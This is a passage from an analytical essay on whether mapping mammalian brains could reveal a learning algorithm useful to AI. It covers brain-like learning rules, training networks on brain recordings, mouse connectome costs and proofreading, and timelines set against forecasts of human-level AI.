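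The evidence so far is discouraging, since brain-like alternatives to backpropagation have scaled poorly. The most striking counterexample is that place cells can learn a location from a single event, but this is a much narrower task than learning a language. Such a rule might be more useful for adding knowledge to a trained network. Mineault and colleagues note that major new language models have been trained again from random weights, so a network that could keep learning without losing old skills might avoid much of the expense of retraining. Marblestone speculates that brains do this by combining fast and slow changes at synapses, or by replaying memories from the hippocampus to the cortex, but says the details are unclear.

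A more basic objection is that the brain's learning rule may not be much use to AI. Evolution had to build it out of slow, noisy cells with no central controller, and computers don't share those limits. Patel asked whether much of a neuron's elaborate chemistry merely does what a computer does by changing a number, and Marblestone thought this was mostly right. For example, a neuron may have to send signals to its nucleus and back to rescale all its synapses, while a programmer can do the same with one line of code. If the cortex turns out to use a rough approximation of backpropagation, engineers already have a better version in backpropagation itself.

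One reply is that people learn from little data despite these limits, so the brain must be doing something that current AI does not. That is a good reason to study the brain, but the difference could be in its architecture or objectives rather than its learning rule. Another reply is that a local rule would suit chips that, like the brain, save energy by storing memories where they compute. Neurons' randomness might also be useful, because some algorithms work by sampling many possible explanations, and a noisy cell generates samples without extra work. A biological rule could therefore be worth having, but nobody has yet found one that is clearly better than backpropagation on a computer.

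### A new set of objectives

Innate objectives could reduce the number of examples needed for learning, as in the search for food, and engineers could use them with backpropagation. The savings would be large only if these objectives account for much of how efficiently humans learn, work in a system without a human body or childhood, and provide something developers could not easily invent themselves.

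The last condition might not be met, because AI researchers might already have an objective copied from the hypothalamus, as they did with temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton devised that method before neuroscientists recognised something like it in the dopamine system.

Marblestone suggests that each area of the cortex has the objective of predicting any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns mainly to predict what comes next. Ten variables can be divided into known and missing ones in 1,022 ways, so a single experience could provide practice at many predictions. But these predictions overlap heavily, and engineers already train some models to fill in gaps. The variety of steering cells and the work on songbirds make innate objectives worth investigating, but neither shows how much such objectives reduce the data needed for learning.

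### Training AI on brain data

Engineers could also use recordings without understanding them. Marblestone describes a network that learns to name the animal in a picture and, at the same time, to predict the brain activity of a person looking at it. Its objective has two parts:

L = L_label + β · L_brain

L_label measures errors in naming the animal, L_brain measures errors in predicting the brain activity, and β sets how much L_brain counts. Researchers hope the network will represent animals more as people do, and so make fewer strange mistakes. This approach needs recordings but no wiring map.

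Mineault and colleagues report some early successes. Moussa and colleagues further trained three families of speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising speech, and relied less on low-level features of the sound. But researchers who trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions found no benefit, possibly because they had too little data.

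A serious obstacle is how little data brain recordings provide. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of human behaviour at no more than 10. Mineault and colleagues therefore use 10 bits per second as a target for brain recordings. At that rate, 100 hours in a scanner would yield 3.6 million bits, or 450 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. Asking people questions online is also much cheaper than scanning them, and models trained on people's judgements of which pictures look alike have already become better at learning from a few examples.

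Brain data could make AI much cheaper only if a small amount of it changed how a network generalises enough to replace a vast amount of ordinary data. The speech experiments improved models that were already trained, which falls far short of replacing that much data. Brain recordings may be more valuable for safety, because they could contain information that a person's behaviour does not reveal, such as whether they intend to deceive.

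### Whether prediction counts as understanding

Jain and Lichtman doubt that anyone will find a simple explanation for the brain, because evolution assembled it from so many accidents. They propose judging understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences neurons or cuts connections, and generate artificial connectomes indistinguishable from real ones. They also hope the detailed wiring will inspire AI that needs less energy and data.

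A model could pass all three tests without giving engineers a learning algorithm. Engineers might build a perfect simulation of an adult mouse's visual cortex into an AI system as a ready-made component, but the simulation could not learn if its weights were fixed, like those of the fly models. Similarly, a generator of artificial connectomes could reproduce the patterns in adult wiring without representing the process that created them. Lillicrap and Kording's standard, which requires the architecture, objective and learning rule, is closer to what engineers need.

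The two standards would largely converge if the tests covered learning. Suppose a model received an animal's wiring and activity before training and correctly predicted how each synapse would change, even during tasks unlike any in the model's training data. The model would then contain a working version of f in the general learning rule. Engineers could try f in an artificial network even if nobody could write it as a short formula. But no existing large map includes the before-and-after measurements needed to build such a model.

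## What a mammalian map would cost and how many years the work needs

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses. The usual next target is the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. Published cost estimates range from about $30 million to more than $20 billion, and differ mainly in how much manual proofreading they include.

### Published estimates for a mouse

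The highest figures come from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical research charity Wellcome. It recommends aiming for a complete mouse map in 10 to 15 years, so between 2033 and 2038. According to Schons, the plan called for 20 electron microscopes to run continuously for about five years and produce 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing cheaper mapping methods, adapted a cost breakdown from Wellcome's report, and its version also includes $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons with software. The total is roughly $8–22 billion, of which proofreading is 86 to 95 per cent.

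Newer estimates are far lower. Schons thinks a mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he estimates low hundreds of millions for the first map and tens of millions for each one after that. Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio and other groups are trying to bring the cost down to the low tens of millions per mouse brain.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US government for $150 million to map five brains in five years, an average of $30 million per brain. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and storage, and the rest would cover running costs. The team would finish a male mouse by the end of the second year, then map a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These species differ widely in social behaviour. But Payne runs E11 Bio, which Marblestone's organisation launched,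 so both have a stake in the mapping method. Nobody has yet used it on a whole mammalian brain.

### The price per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and recent zebrafish projects about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their findings, shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron today. The table multiplies these prices by the number of neurons.

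| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The price of $100 per neuron applies only to small animals. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume, so there is 20 times as much tissue to image and trace for each neuron. At the same price per unit of tissue, each mouse neuron would cost $2,000 to map.

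Reaching $1 by 2030 would also require the price to fall much faster than it has so far. Between the first worm map in 1986 and the recent fish projects, the price per neuron halved about every five years. To fall from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. Marblestone points to DNA sequencing as a precedent. Its cost fell about a million-fold in ten years, halving every six months, after companies switched to a method that read many fragments of DNA at once. He hopes that replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes will do something similar for brain maps. This is reasonable, but it is a forecast about a new technology, not an extrapolation of the existing trend.

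For a human brain, Schons multiplies his mouse figures by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. Multiplying Marblestone's target of $10–30 million per mouse by 1,000 gives $10–30 billion. Marblestone doubts that researchers need every neuron in a human brain, and would start with the steering circuits. If these make up about 4 per cent of the brain, as Byrnes's rough estimate implies, and cost scales with volume, mapping them would cost $0.4–1.2 billion at Marblestone's target price.

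### Why proofreading costs so much

Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain with 2023 technology might take about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours per neuron, far less than the 40 hours or more Schons gives for a mouse neuron.

The MICrONS data suggest a larger total. E11 Bio (2025) notes that tracing about 1,500 neurons in that map took more than a million manual corrections, or about 700 per neuron. A full-time proofreader makes around 500 corrections a week. At that pace, proofreading a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 2 million person-years. The true figure is probably lower, because more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few branches. But the cost could still exceed Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion, and E11 Bio mentions tens of billions of dollars.

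Two approaches could remove most of this work, and the first is better software. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize real branches. When tracing leaves a neuron in fragments, PATHFINDER scores possible joins by how plausible the resulting cell would be, and it rejects many of the errors that people used to catch. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Januszewski and Jain write that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

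If the whole 80-fold reduction carried over to Wellcome's plan, the cost of proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million. Imaging, alignment and tracing would still cost about $1 billion, so the total would be $1.1–1.4 billion. Bringing a mouse map down to $100 million would therefore require making these other steps about ten times cheaper, as well as automating proofreading.

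The other approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them, as E11 Bio does with protein barcodes. Ten proteins that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible barcodes. If each protein has an even chance of appearing in a neuron, two neighbouring neurons would share a barcode only about once in a thousand cases. If the software joined two branches with different barcodes, it could detect the mistake without a person checking.

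Barcodes would also help to bridge gaps in the images, which are a serious problem in electron microscopy because a lost or damaged section interrupts every neuron that passes through it. E11 Bio says that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and that a mouse brain would require doing so about 500 times. Expanded tissue needs fewer cuts, since a light microscope can image thick slabs. Light microscopes are also cheaper than electron microscopes, which matters once proofreading is no longer the largest cost. But the method has not been shown to work reliably at scale. A project would have to deliver the barcodes to nearly every neuron, expand hundreds of slabs evenly and match them at the edges, and a failure at any stage could bring back the manual work.

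### Funding and progress in late 2026

Current spending is modest. The main US effort is the National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme BRAIN CONNECTS. Schons says it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record for a Harvard-led team describes a pilot of 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, and lists $3.3 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The Allen Institute's project received $5.6 million that year, according to NIH. At their combined rate of about $9 million a year, the two grants would total $100 million after about 11 years.

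The money is also less secure than the programme's ten-year plan suggests. In 2025, connectome teams that included Harvard lost federal grants when the government cut the university's funding, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard offered to work with researchers to cover up to 80 per cent of lost grants until June 2026. The programme has continued to invite proposals, and NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* calls for scalable mapping technology, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

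Some of the newest funding is going to smaller maps. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map, now has a $19 million project at the University of Vermont, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Bock wants to image samples for researchers who lack the technology, so that they can compare the samples, rather than find another "Mount Everest" to map. This won't bring a map of a whole mouse brain much closer, but it may be more useful for studying learning, because that requires comparing animals with different experiences.

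### From a map to a learning algorithm

These budgets don't cover finding a learning algorithm. A finished mouse map would still show a brain at only one moment. Researchers would also need, at a minimum, maps of animals that have learned something, recordings from the same animals, an interpretation of the data, and an AI method based on that interpretation. Nobody has published a schedule for all of this work, and the available evidence supports only wide ranges for how long it would take.

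Five to twelve years is a reasonable range for the first map. The low figure comes from Schons's five-year path and the high one from the late end of Wellcome's goal. Marblestone and Payne's two-year timeline would require full funding immediately and no serious technical problems. The map would cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion if AI does nearly all the proofreading, and many times that if it doesn't.

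**Maps of trained and untrained animals.** Since mapping kills the animal, researchers have to compare groups. A standard formula for the number of animals needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is how much untrained animals naturally differ on some measure, such as the share of large synapses, and Δ is how much training changes it. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If training changes the measure by as much as animals naturally differ, each group needs 16 mice, or 32 maps in total. If the effect is twice as large, eight maps are enough. At $20 million each, that comes to $160–640 million, and probably takes another two to five years once a production line exists.

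Mapping pieces of a brain would be cheaper than mapping all of it. Wellcome says a complete reference map will be most useful alongside many smaller volumes from animals whose neural activity or molecules researchers have also measured. A laboratory could use the complete map to trace an axon in a small sample back to its likely source.

MICrONS is the closest precedent for matching recordings to a wiring map. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, it took more than 150 scientists more than seven years. It covered one cubic millimetre of brain from one mouse that was not learning a task. The zebrafish project began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. Schons expected its finished map in 2026, but as of September, Januszewski and Jain had released only a preliminary version and described the fully proofread map as upcoming. Three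 to seven years therefore seems realistic for a set of mice recorded during learning, and much of this work could happen while other teams work on the first map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* places datasets that combine structure, activity and behaviour in its $10 million tier and comprehensive mouse datasets in its $1 billion tier.

Interpretation is the hardest stage to estimate. Jain and Lichtman write that, forty years after the first worm map, there is still no grand synthesis of the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour. A mouse has more than 200,000 times as many neurons as a worm.

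The worm's history may be too pessimistic a guide, though. For most of those decades nobody could activate its neurons one by one while recording many of the others, and models improved quickly once researchers did so. Even now, Schons notes, the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons. In the fly's mushroom body, the 2020 map helped to explain the source of the teaching signal almost at once, because experiments had already established most of the learning rule. Finding a learning rule is also a smaller task than explaining a whole animal. The work could take three years if the data clearly favour one of the existing candidates, but it might well take twenty if the cortex uses several rules or one that nobody has proposed. With 100 researchers at $200,000 a year each, it would cost $60–400 million.

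**A working AI method.** Byrnes's analysis, described below, suggests three to ten years.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse map | 5–12 years | $0.1–1 billion |
| Maps of trained and untrained mice | 2–5 years more | $0.16–0.64 billion |
| Matched recordings | 3–7 years, alongside the mapping | $0.01–1 billion |
| Interpretation | 3–20 years more | $0.06–0.4 billion |
| A working AI method | 3–10 years more | at least several million dollars |

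These stages would take 13 to 47 years if done one after another, with the recordings running in parallel. Counting from the end of 2026, that means a result between about 2040 and the early 2070s. The first four stages would cost about $0.3–3 billion, close to Marblestone's estimate of hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars for a concentrated effort. The cost estimate is more reliable than the schedule, because the range of years doesn't account for the possibility that interpretation fails.

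The stages don't have to happen in this order. Experiments on single synapses and dendrites have already revealed parts of several learning rules without a whole-brain map. A team could record and map small pieces of cortex from trained mice now. If that were enough to find the rule, the total would fall to between 9 and 37 years, and the earliest date would be about 2036.

### How far AI could shorten the work

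Jain and Lichtman argue that AI is essential for interpreting brain maps as well as making them. They want models that infer missing synaptic strengths from recordings and find wiring patterns that people would overlook. AI systems can also propose and test candidate learning rules far faster than a human team. In the zebrafish forecasting contest, one such system has already matched the best human-designed model while using a small fraction of the computation.

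But many of the difficulties in finding a learning rule come from missing data, which faster analysis does not supply. If two rules predict the same wiring and activity, someone has to design an experiment for which their predictions differ and run it on animals. Mice take days or weeks to learn a task, and fixing, expanding and imaging their brains takes longer.

Suppose the work needs five rounds of research, each with 9 months in the laboratory and 15 months of analysis, for a total of ten years. If AI cuts the analysis to one month per round, the total falls to just over four years. Making the analysis instantaneous would save only five more months, because the laboratory work alone takes three years and nine months.

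AI could help further by choosing experiments well enough that three rounds achieve what would otherwise take five, or by controlling robots that run many experiments in parallel. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because brain mapping has dozens of steps that depend on each other, chemistry and physics fix how long some of them take, and much of the skill comes from years of hands-on practice. That seems right for the next few years but is less certain for the 2030s, when much better robots might do much of the laboratory work. For now, AI could plausibly bring interpretation towards the lower end of its range rather than make it trivial.

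### From a learning rule to a trained system

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, estimated how long it would take to turn an understanding of the brain's learning algorithm into powerful AI. He assumed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence depends on one main learning algorithm, that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and that people can understand it. Under these assumptions, he thought it plausible (a probability above 25 per cent) that industrial-scale systems would follow in less than ten years.

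Part of that time would go to building tools. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in 2012, to the billion-parameter language model GPT-2 in 2019, and during those years engineers built software libraries and specialised chips. Byrnes expected much of this infrastructure, along with the people and the money, to carry over to a new kind of algorithm, so he guessed three to six years.

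He also expected training to be cheap. An earlier estimate put the brain's computing at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds. Simulating a person's learning up to the age of 30 would therefore take

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used a tenth as many operations in 14 days, so at the same speed the full run would take 140 days. Byrnes thought the real number could be much smaller, because a programmer who understands a circuit need not simulate its cells. For example, a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm can become one line of code that computes a sine wave.

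The weak point is the assumption that the brain's learning algorithm is both very different from those used in current AI and much better. That assumption would be wrong if the cortex merely approximates backpropagation, or if the brain's efficiency comes mainly from its innate objectives.

### Whether the results would arrive in time

Some leading AI developers expect human-level AI well before the earliest of these dates, so it may arrive before anyone has mapped a mouse brain or worked out how a mouse learns. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company,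 expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years.

Marblestone accepts this. He told Patel that such research is "not super practical and relevant" in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. When they spoke in 2025, his own timelines were around ten years. That would leave time to map several mammals and better understand the steering circuits, if someone paid for a very large push. But even 2035 is before the earliest date for an AI method in the schedule above, so a funder who wants a new learning algorithm to build the first human-level AI is probably too late.

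There would still be reasons to do the work. An AI that meets Legg's definition might still use far more energy and data than a brain, and developers would want to reduce both. Marblestone also argues that a few billion dollars is a small price for an answer when companies are spending trillions on processors. And if AI does become very good at interpretation, the main limit will be laboratory data, which takes years to collect, and software can't easily speed that up. This is a reason to start recording and mapping trained animals early, before anyone knows how to analyse the results. The argument weakens if the same AI can invent better learning algorithms without studying a brain.
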